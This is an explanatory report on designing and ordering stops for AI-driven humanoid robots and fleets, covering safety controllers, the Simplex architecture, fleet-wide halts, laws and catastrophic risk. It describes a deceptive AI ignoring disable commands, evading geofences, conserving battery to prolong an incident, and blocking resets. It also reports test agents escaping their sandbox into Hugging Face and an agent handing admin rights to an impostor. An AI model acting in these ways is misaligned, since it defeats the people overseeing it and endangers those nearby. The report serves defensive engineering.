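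After an emergency stop, a person restores $B$ with a key switch from a spot with a view of the robot, and no network message can restore it. With the five-missed-heartbeat limit calculated earlier, each robot would have about 1,300 false stops a year. At five minutes per manual reset, it would lose 108 hours, or over 5 percent of its working time. With a limit of ten misses, the whole fleet would lose about 11 hours a year if radio losses were independent, though bursts of loss would raise both figures. A well-chosen timeout or a second radio is a better remedy than a remote reset, which would give an intruder something to attack. A robot that merely pauses for a passer-by can continue by itself once the safety controller's own sensors detect a clear path.

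The battery isolator disconnects everything on the robot, including the main controller and any reserve supply. Its position matters because a robot can fall on top of it. The humanoid that thrashed on the floor in Beijing lay on its back, so an isolator between its shoulder blades would have been out of reach. A pull handle on each hip, with a loop that a hook on a pole can catch, would let someone disconnect the battery without stepping between its arms.

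### What the safety controller measures for itself

A compromised main controller can falsify any reading it passes on, so the safety controller has its own sensors. A current sensor on the battery cable detects whether the motors are drawing power and switches a warning light on the robot's shoulder. A motion sensor measures the robot's speed, and a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The safety controller never has to balance the robot, so it does not need duplicates of the sensors in all 29 joints, which would cost far more.

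With these sensors, the safety controller can trigger a stop before anyone presses a button. It needs a rule for when to intervene, and engineers have studied such rules for about three decades.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a complex, high-performance controller runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when the complex one brings the machine too close to danger. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes early work on the approach, which engineers first used to try out new controllers safely. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presents a way to keep one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

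In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a faster program is too complex to prove. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program fails the check or misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct even if the fast program was written to sabotage it, which makes the principle attractive for an AI whose aims nobody can verify.

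A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list because no quick test shows whether the command is the right one. So the decision module checks whether the simple controller could still recover the machine afterwards. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that can be handled by a second controller, which uses control laws from the much older 747.

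*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the exact terms. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A common rule switches to the simple controller when

$$\text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } R \le L\,\Delta t$$

where $x$ is the current state, $R$ is the set of recoverable states, $L$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and $\Delta t$ is the time between checks. The margin keeps the machine from leaving $R$ between two checks.

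The backup controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the wider family of such methods, cites Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a fixed roll and pull-up. For a wheeled cart, the backup can be a brake.

A humanoid has no equally simple backup, because staying upright takes complex software. The warehouse design can guarantee only a halt of up to one second, possibly followed by a fall. A state is then recoverable if the fall would hit nobody, and the nearest person must be at least this far away when the stop begins:

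$$d = h + (v_r + v_p)(t_s + T)$$

Here $h$ is the robot's height, $v_r$ and $v_p$ are the speeds at which the robot and the person approach each other, $t_s$ is the sensing delay and $T$ is the time limit for the halt. For a robot 1.63 metres tall, with the robot and the person both walking at 1.5 metres a second, a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds and a limit of one second for the halt, the distance is 4.9 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres a second reduces the distance to 3.6 metres. The formula assumes that the robot does not speed up during the halt and that the person stops walking once the robot starts to fall.

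In a warehouse aisle, a 4.9-metre limit would stop a robot that was working normally almost every time someone came round the corner. The design therefore suits areas that people rarely enter. It does not make it safe to work beside a humanoid that an intruder might control.

A better backup could shrink that distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two approaches, one that puts a heavy burden of proof on the backup and the decision logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and proves that checks made while the machine runs can replace advance proof of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally gave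 unsafe commands. A learned balance network could in principle serve similarly as a humanoid's backup, but the decision module would have to predict how the robot's feet will meet the floor, which a simple computer cannot do.

### What the switching logic must be able to trust

The decision module can protect people from a bad controller only if that controller cannot interfere with it. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed.

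Sha proposes protecting the simple part by moving it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one job, so that operating system faults cannot affect it. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to a complex controller that malware has infected. Its decision module monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the state of the machine, so it could detect an intrusion before the robot came near anyone. This monitoring would help less against a deceptive AI, because the approved software would be running normally.

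*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, and that a crash in the underlying operating system can stop them. In the warehouse design, a separate timer turns $S$ off if the safety controller misses a cycle.

The decision module also needs trustworthy sensor readings. If the main controller supplied the distance to the nearest person and overstated it by 3 metres, the robot could come within 1.9 metres of somebody at full speed before the safety controller reacted. In the formula, $h$ must include the largest load, because a robot that falls while carrying a long box can hit someone further away.

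*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how some decision modules return control to the complex controller once the machine has recovered. This makes sense after a brief disturbance, but only a person should return control after an emergency stop.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run the neural networks and the safety monitor on a single chip. The networks run under Linux, while the monitor, sensing and motor commands run under a second operating system. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both operating systems, keeps them separate. The team reports that, in tests on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned controller. They object to separate computers because small machines have little room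 or power for duplicate hardware. That objection is fair for a drone, but a 66-kilogram humanoid can carry a second small circuit board, and putting the final safeguard there protects it from flaws in the hypervisor.

Simplex also does not restrict what the AI does within the safe states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. A robot that moves safely but packs the wrong medicine never triggers the switch, so people still need a button to stop harm that the sensors cannot measure.

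### NVIDIA's Halos and IGX Thor

Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a runtime safety system, in June 2026. NVIDIA presents it as the industry's first complete safety system for robots. According to NVIDIA, the system's computer, IGX Thor, combines the power to run AI models with built-in safety functions. Part of its software, Halos OS, uses AI agents and cameras mounted around a building to adjust how robots behave.

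Agility Robotics will use IGX Thor to detect people near its fifth-generation Digit, and calls it a key part of the robot's safety concept. This would be a large improvement on a robot that depends on a fence. A laser scanner measures distances in a flat plane and cannot tell a person from a pallet, so an AI that recognizes people could prevent many false stops.

However, detecting a person and removing torque are separate jobs. Neither account explains or reports testing how IGX Thor's safety functions would behave if an intruder controlled the AI software on the same computer. NVIDIA promotes IGX Thor as combining AI computing and safety, whereas the warehouse design depends on keeping them apart. The two approaches are compatible if IGX Thor can only request stops and separate hardware carries them out. Digit already has a separate onboard safety controller that could carry out those stops.

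Certification was still under way at launch. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, was inspecting IGX Thor and Halos OS for readiness, and TÜV SÜD had already inspected the underlying chip and core software against a standard for cars. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that prepares robot makers for certification. Outside bodies make the final decision, which matters because NVIDIA both owns the laboratory and sells the product.

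### Five controls under four conditions

The table applies to a robot whose emergency stop and interlock act directly on the drives, and whose main controller carries out remote disable commands and enforces the geofence. It covers a deceptive AI that can do everything the main controller can.

| Control | Accidental fault | Outsider without access | Compromised main controller | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
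| Emergency stop | Holds: a cut wire stops the robot, and a second channel covers a stuck part | Holds: no radio or network reaches the wires | Holds: no software there can restore torque | Depends: someone must see a reason to press it, and the robot must not reach the reset |
| Hardware interlock | Holds: a broken wire stops the robot, and a second channel covers a stuck switch | Holds: bypassing it takes physical access | Holds: the switch acts without the main controller | Depends: a robot with hands might hold a gate switch closed |
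| Remote disable | Depends: a lost heartbeat stops the robot, but a lost command does nothing | Depends: it needs authentication against forgery and a heartbeat against jamming | Fails: the intruder can delete the command | Fails: the AI can ignore the command |
| Geofence | Depends: the position and the map must be right | Depends: counterfeit satellite signals can shift the position | Fails: the intruder can move the boundary | Fails: the AI can ignore the boundary |
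| Firmware lock | Depends: it catches damaged code at start-up but not a later crash | Depends: it blocks unsigned code but not an attack on a flaw in signed code | Depends: it can protect the safety firmware but does not remove the intruder | Depends: it can protect the safety firmware but accepts an AI that the owner approved |

As described earlier, separate hardware could enforce remote disable and the geofence instead, which would turn their failures in the table into "depends".

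### What EU law requires from 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the safety requirements that new machines must meet.

Point 1.1.9 concerns corruption, meaning tampering or accidental damage to software, data or hardware. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. That evidence should be stored in the safety controller, because an intruder on the main controller could rewrite a log stored on the main controller.

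Under point 1.2.1, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

A robot probably does not meet these rules if its main controller can ignore the stop. After the published takeovers of Unitree's robots, a maker would struggle to call a takeover unforeseeable. But the regulation does not explicitly require a separate safety controller or a hardwired button, and in its preamble the European Union asks only for proportionate measures against malicious third parties. A maker might argue that good passwords and signed updates are enough.

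A deceptive AI fits the text less well, because a robot's own AI is not a third party. The closest rule applies to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct them so that they remain safe.

Under point 1.2.4.3, as in ISO's emergency-stop standard, the emergency stop must work in every operating mode, latch, and not restart the machine on release. It must also stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and point 1.2.1 adds that no moving part or held object may fall. These requirements conflict for a humanoid, because cutting its power can make it fall. The emergency-stop rule allows protective movements where necessary, so a robot could sit down before its power is cut. The maker would still have to justify the fall if the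 power is cut before the robot has sat down.

These rules do not reach every robot. The regulation excludes machines designed for military or police use and research machines in temporary laboratory use.

The consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation dated 29 May 2026 predates an amendment made that July. In that amendment, the European Union removed machinery from most of the direct reach of the AI Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements to carry over include the AI Act's human-oversight rule, which includes a stop that leaves the system in a safe state. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to AI-driven robots without these additions for about a year and a half.

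EN 50742 is the planned European standard on protecting machinery against corruption. Makers that follow a standard cited under the regulation can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a final draft was in the formal vote as of 5 October 2026. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication. Many position papers had asked for the new cybersecurity rules to start later, but the Commission foresaw no delay. If the standard is late, the law still applies, and some makers may need an independent assessor to check their machines.

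IBF Solutions describes four security levels in EN 50742, from 0 for a machine on a completely isolated network to 3 for one very likely to be attacked. It also describes requirements for secure start-up and updates, which would make the safety firmware harder to corrupt. However, the published scope of the 2025 draft covers point 1.1.9 and only the parts of point 1.2.1 on outside influences and update logs, and it excludes the safety of control systems. A maker could therefore comply fully with EN 50742 and still build a robot whose stop signal passes through the main controller.

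### An acceptance test

A test with healthy software would not reveal that weakness. If someone presses the button in the Siemens cell, for instance, the robot comes to a standstill as long as its own programs cooperate. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to build machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable, and a buyer could ask for a test that assumes the main controller is already lost:

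1. Hang the robot from a gantry in a loose harness, so that it can walk but cannot hit the floor.
2. Give independent testers full control of the main controller, along with the wiring diagrams and several weeks to prepare. They may run any software and send any command, but they may not touch the hardware.
3. While their software keeps the robot moving, press the stop button.
4. Measure the time until the motors receive no more current, with a meter on the battery cable and others on the motor cables. None of them may rely on the robot's own reports.
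5. Leave the stop engaged for a day while the testers try to restore motion.
6. Reset the robot locally and check that it stays still until someone gives a separate start command.
7. Repeat the test with each way of removing torque disabled in turn.

In the warehouse design, the current should stop within about 1.02 seconds when the drives block it and about 1.2 seconds when only the contactor works. Testers should press the button while the robot is walking, lifting and getting up, and while the main controller is restarting or flooding the safety controller with messages.

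If 300 presses of the stop button produce no failure, the rate of random failures is probably below 1 percent. That figure does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attack that works once will usually work again. The design should therefore fail if the testers' attacks succeed even once. An attack also succeeds if the robot loses torque on time but later gets up without a local reset.

Human testers may miss a route that a more capable AI would find to bypass the stop. An engineer should therefore also trace every wire and data link between the main controller and the parts that remove torque, and explain why none of these connections can block or clear a stop. The warehouse design has few enough connections to check by hand.

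The maker would have to repeat the test after any change to the safety firmware, drives or wiring. Changing only the AI model on the main controller would not require a new test, because the testers could already run any software on that controller.

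## Could a whole fleet be stopped, and who could order it?

An acceptance test shows whether one robot's stop works, but much less about whether a fleet of 10,000 can be stopped, because the robots may all depend on the same part, signing key or server, which could fail for all of them at once. A fleet-wide stop also needs someone with the authority to order it and a way to get the order to every site.

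### Ten robots or ten thousand

Suppose an owner orders 10,000 robots to stop, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to stop. If the failures are independent, about 10 robots will keep moving. The number will be between 4 and 17 more than 97 percent of the time, so the owner can plan for it.

Now suppose the robots also share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of disabling every stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards or machines at once. On average, the flaw would disable the stops on 100 robots, but in practice it would disable either none or all 10,000. An owner who hires enough staff to catch 100 runaway robots is therefore preparing for an outcome this flaw can't produce.

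With $N$ robots, an individual failure probability $p$ and a common-cause probability $q$, the expected number still moving is

$$N\,[\,q + (1-q)\,p\,]$$

which comes to about 110 here. Making each robot's stop ten times more reliable lowers that only to 101, while halving the chance of the shared flaw lowers it to 60.

Routine tests measure $p$ well but $q$ badly. If staff press all 10,000 buttons every day, they find about ten faulty stops a day. But these tests won't find a flaw that appears only when an attacker triggers it, however many robots are tested.

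### What diversity buys

An owner could split the fleet into groups whose stops share no parts, keys or suppliers. The table assumes each group's design has its own 1 percent chance of a disabling flaw.

| Groups | Robots in each | Chance that at least one group fails to stop | Chance that the whole fleet fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
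| 4 | 2,500 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

The expected toll is 100 robots in every row. Splitting the fleet makes the worst case much rarer but smaller failures more common. This is worthwhile if people can contain 2,500 robots but not 10,000, but not if 2,500 would already be a disaster.

Putting two unrelated stops in each robot reduces the number of robots expected to fail to stop. In the warehouse design described earlier, the drives and the contactor can each remove torque. If each has a 1 percent chance of a fleet-wide flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, so the expected number in a fleet of 10,000 is one. If a tenth of that 1 percent comes from a cause that affects both, such as a common chip, the expected number is about 11. This is still a far better return than using a second supplier for half the fleet, so money should be spent on the second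 stop in each robot first.

In a fleet of 10,000 robots, if a different key signs the safety firmware for each group of 1,000, a thief needs ten keys to reach the whole fleet. The benefit disappears if one employee holds all ten keys or one server stores them all.

### Two fleets that stopped by accident

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report, counts more than 100, citing Chinese media. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese portal ifeng, gives 80 to 100. According to the column, cars behind ran into some of the stopped vehicles, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the SOS button nor the phone in the car brought help. Police said nobody was injured, according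 to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

The cause is not settled. Police said a systems fault was likely, and Baidu had not commented when Bloomberg reported in April. The ifeng column attributes the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that makes the car stop where it is. This commentator's account would explain why so many cars stopped on the same evening, but it is not an official finding.

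If the column is right, the cars stopped because they lost their link, as a heartbeat is supposed to make them do. That is sensible for one car on a side street, but 100 cars stopping together on ring roads create new hazards and give the staff who should help them 100 emergencies at once. A Chinese national standard, whose final draft was ready in June, would require driverless cars to handle a lost link or failed remote help by themselves.

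Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended 100 days after the outage, with most of the cars parked under covers. Bloomberg's sources said China had also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that robotaxi authorisations were back in force. Two rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said in April that their services were running normally, so a city with several suppliers would have kept some of its robotaxis.

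In San Francisco, the cars' shared weakness was their reliance on a limited number of people to answer their requests. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of the city, and cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stalled at dark traffic lights. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Waymo's explanation that the cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm, and that the blackout caused a spike in requests that delayed the answers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the decisions went well. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

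Requests for remote help can quickly outnumber the staff available to answer them. In an invented example, each of 800 cars normally requests help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. Four people can handle those 200 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car request help once every ten minutes, the company needs 80 people. Any fleet that relies on remote staff has the same problem, including one whose robots need a person's approval to restart.

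The two cases are evidence that one cause can halt many machines. But both fleets were running their makers' own software when they stopped, so the cases don't indicate whether an owner could halt a fleet whose software an attacker controls.

### If the stops fail

Four fallbacks remain if a shared flaw has disabled the stops. They all work independently of the robot's software, but each depends on where people can go and how long they can wait.

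| Fallback | Access it assumes | Time it assumes | If robots can recharge themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the batteries to run down | None | Hours at work, perhaps days at rest | Fails |
| Switching off the chargers | One breaker per site, out of the robots' reach | The same wait, starting from the last charge | Works unless they find another socket or a spare battery |
| Shutting the robots in | Doors that people can close from outside and robots cannot open | Minutes to close, then the same wait | Fails if a working charger is inside |
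| Disconnecting each battery by hand | Someone within reach of every robot | Minutes per robot | Works, provided no robot can reconnect a battery |

Agility says that Digit runs for up to four hours on a charge. A robot walking at 1.5 metres a second would cover 21.6 kilometres in that time, so battery life limits how long an incident lasts but doesn't protect people nearby. If the fleet's charge levels were spread evenly between empty and full, half the robots would stop within two hours, but a quarter of them, or 2,500, would still be moving after three. A deceptive AI could also make a robot sit still to save energy, and if sitting used a tenth of the power, the battery would last 40 hours.

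Switching off the chargers works best with a breaker that someone has to operate by hand, because an intruder may be able to turn a networked charger back on. An owner could also make the cutoff automatic with a slow, manual version of a heartbeat signal, in which the chargers work only after a member of staff turns a key at the start of each eight-hour shift. If nobody turns the key again, the fleet runs out of power within 12 hours, as long as the robots keep working.

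Barriers conflict with fire safety. Emergency exits open with a push so that people can leave a burning building quickly, but a humanoid robot can push them open too. If the site has room, an outer fence with a gate that staff lock after leaving avoids the conflict.

The time needed to disconnect a fleet by hand depends mostly on how the robots are spread out. If disconnecting each robot takes two people five minutes, 500 warehouses with 20 robots and four staff each could finish in 50 minutes, once someone had reached every warehouse by phone. Four people at a single depot with 10,000 robots would need more than 17 days without a break. These estimates assume that people can approach the robots, but a robot that is swinging its arms may have to be left until its battery runs down.

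Combining the methods makes each less demanding. Staff could leave, lock the outer gate, switch off the chargers from outside and wait four hours for the batteries to run down, all without touching a robot. That would take too long if someone were trapped inside.

### One command that stops every robot

A central disable command would avoid most of this work, but an intruder who gained access to it could stop every robot the owner has. In Wuhan, about 100 stopped cars blocked main roads. Ten thousand robots stopping at once in hospitals, warehouses and streets would do more damage, and a rival, an extortionist or a hostile state might want to cause it.

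A fleet-wide stop command is worth having only if its genuine uses prevent more harm than its false ones cause. Suppose a fleet needs an emergency halt once every 1,000 years, and an intruder or a mistake triggers a false one once every 20 years. There would be 50 false halts for every genuine one, so a genuine halt would have to prevent more than 50 times the harm that a false one causes. It probably would not for robot vacuums, but it easily could for strong humanoids that share one AI model.

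The stop command also needs protection against impostors. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A fleet operator could require two people in different places to sign the command, each with their own key. That would delay a genuine halt until the second person, who might be asleep, had signed.

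A fleet-wide stop should be gentler than pressing every robot's emergency stop button. If one humanoid in a hundred cannot sit down within a second, as in the earlier example, a fleet-wide emergency stop would make about 100 robots fall at once. A central command could instead give each robot's main controller five minutes to finish the current movement and sit the robot down, after which the safety controller would remove torque. A hijacked robot could misuse those five minutes, but the stop buttons on site would still work immediately.

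A command to stop the whole fleet should go directly to each safety controller, over a link that cannot change the controller's program or release a stop that someone has triggered with a button.

Restarting the fleet takes much longer than halting it. At five minutes each, resetting 10,000 robots by hand would take 833 hours of work, so an owner will want to release a central halt remotely. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but after a break-in the intruder may hold the keys for the release, so resetting by hand is safer.

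### Who may give the order

Perez argues that stopping a robot takes more than a kill switch. It also requires deciding who may stop what, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ depending on who might want to stop the robot.

| Who | What they can stop | What they know | What may hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The nearest robot, with its button | What they can see | Doubt about whether they should interfere |
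| Operator | The robots in their charge | The task and how the robot normally behaves | Pressure to keep the work moving |
| Owner | All its own robots | Reports from all its sites | The cost of lost work |
| Maker | Every connected robot of a model, if it kept that power | The software and faults at other customers | Liability, contracts and reputation |
| State | Usually nothing directly, but it can order others to act | What companies and inspectors report | The need for evidence and a legal basis |

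Permission alone does not make bystanders act. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Boston-area transit station in which an escalator caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, although anyone could have pressed the marked stop button. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Someone who sees a humanoid behaving oddly is even less likely to be sure that anything is wrong, because humanoids are less familiar than escalators and their hazards are less obvious.

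The maker is often the only one with enough information to order a fleet-wide halt, because ten customers who each see one odd incident will each put it down to bad luck. The maker also has the strongest reason to delay, since every customer would learn from a halt that the product is dangerous. Its command may also reach robots in countries where it has no legal authority. For these reasons, an order to stop 10,000 robots should need agreement between people with different interests, though a bystander should be able to stop one robot without asking anyone.

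A state usually needs a company to carry out its order, and the company can do so only as precisely as its controls allow. On 12 June 2026, the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. Similarly, a robot maker that didn't know which of its robots ran a flawed firmware version would have to halt all of them.

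### Laws about stopping AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez points out that the provider has to build the stop and the deployer has to arrange the oversight, but the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. A deployer must also suspend a system it has reason to consider a risk.

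These duties have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, and 2 December 2027 for the rest. Most robots will meet an equivalent of Article 14 through the Machinery Regulation instead.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

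According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill generally applies to systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Grounds for an order include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate, so officials might first have a company limit access or disable one capability. The company carries out the order, and the bill does not give the government its own switch.

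Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports possible fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the required minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, but weaker for a flaw that a maker discovers days before it could cause deaths.

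The bill covers AI models, so it would miss many robots. A humanoid whose AI cost $20 million to train falls below the threshold, regardless of the robot's physical strength. If a covered model planned tasks for 10,000 robots, shutting it down would be equivalent to the lost link in Wuhan, and each robot's response would depend on what its maker had programmed for the loss of its planner. The bill partly addresses this because it could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. As of early October, Congress had not enacted any such law.

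California has asked for advice on an AI kill switch but has not required one. According to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September requires state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch is feasible for the most advanced AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the agencies' recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature, and that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement two years earlier.

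### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez also tried to measure how often a stop happens. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each case under rules he had set in advance. There was no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With physical harm and autonomous systems, including vehicles and robots, the means of stopping was mostly missing. Perez also surveyed 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

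The 80 percent figure does not measure how often stop buttons fail. Most of the database does not concern robots, and successful stops are probably under-represented because a stop that prevents an injury rarely makes the news. Language models from two laboratories may also make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. The contrast between kinds of harm is more useful, and suggests that a law granting authority to halt robots would achieve little on its own because many of the machines lack a working stop.

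Stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. Perez reads this as an early sign of the problem with AI agents. Another possible explanation is that a misbehaving vehicle is easier to notice than a biased score, and its operator can take it off the road.

### Does an off switch settle catastrophic risk?

Some people think an off switch answers fears of an AI catastrophe because anyone can unplug a misbehaving machine, while others think it is useless because a capable AI would never let anyone reach the plug.

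A kill switch can safely stop a whole fleet only if five conditions hold together. Somebody must notice the problem in time, have the authority to act, and be able to reach every robot; no shared flaw may disable the stops; and stopping must do less harm than carrying on. The last condition failed in Wuhan, where the emergency was that the machines had stopped. If each condition held independently 90 percent of the time, the switch would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

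Stopping every robot would still leave an AI on a server running, and much of the equipment for stopping it there does not exist. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They judge that authorities could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but that controls built into the chips lack even working prototypes. Most of the plans they compare rely on some technology that has not yet been prototyped.

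An AI can be stopped without its cooperation. The claim that off switches are useless wrongly assumes otherwise. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This is evidence that outsiders can stop an AI they do not control, though about 700 agents had already taken part in the attack.

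Each robot also carries only a few hours of energy, whereas software on a server can keep running for longer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from a permanent loss of humanity's future, and argues that anyone who claims AI could cause such a loss has to explain why intervention and recovery would both fail. A hijacked fleet of 10,000 humanoids could kill many people in four hours. To cause a permanent loss, the robots would also need electricity, spare parts and repairs for as long as people resisted, or the AI would need another means of harm that no robot's stop button affects, such as a biological weapon.

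People therefore keep an advantage as long as robots do not run the power supply, charging stations and repair shops that serve them. Owners have commercial reasons to automate all three. Automating each one would remove a fallback described above, and a test of the stop button would not reveal the loss.

A fleet can be hard to stop even if every shutdown circuit works, because people depend on the robots. A hospital that uses robots to deliver medicine cannot halt them for a day unless enough staff still know how to make the deliveries, so its managers will hesitate to give the order. Stopping the robots for one shift each year would show the hospital how many people it needs to replace them and give managers practice at ordering a halt outside an emergency.
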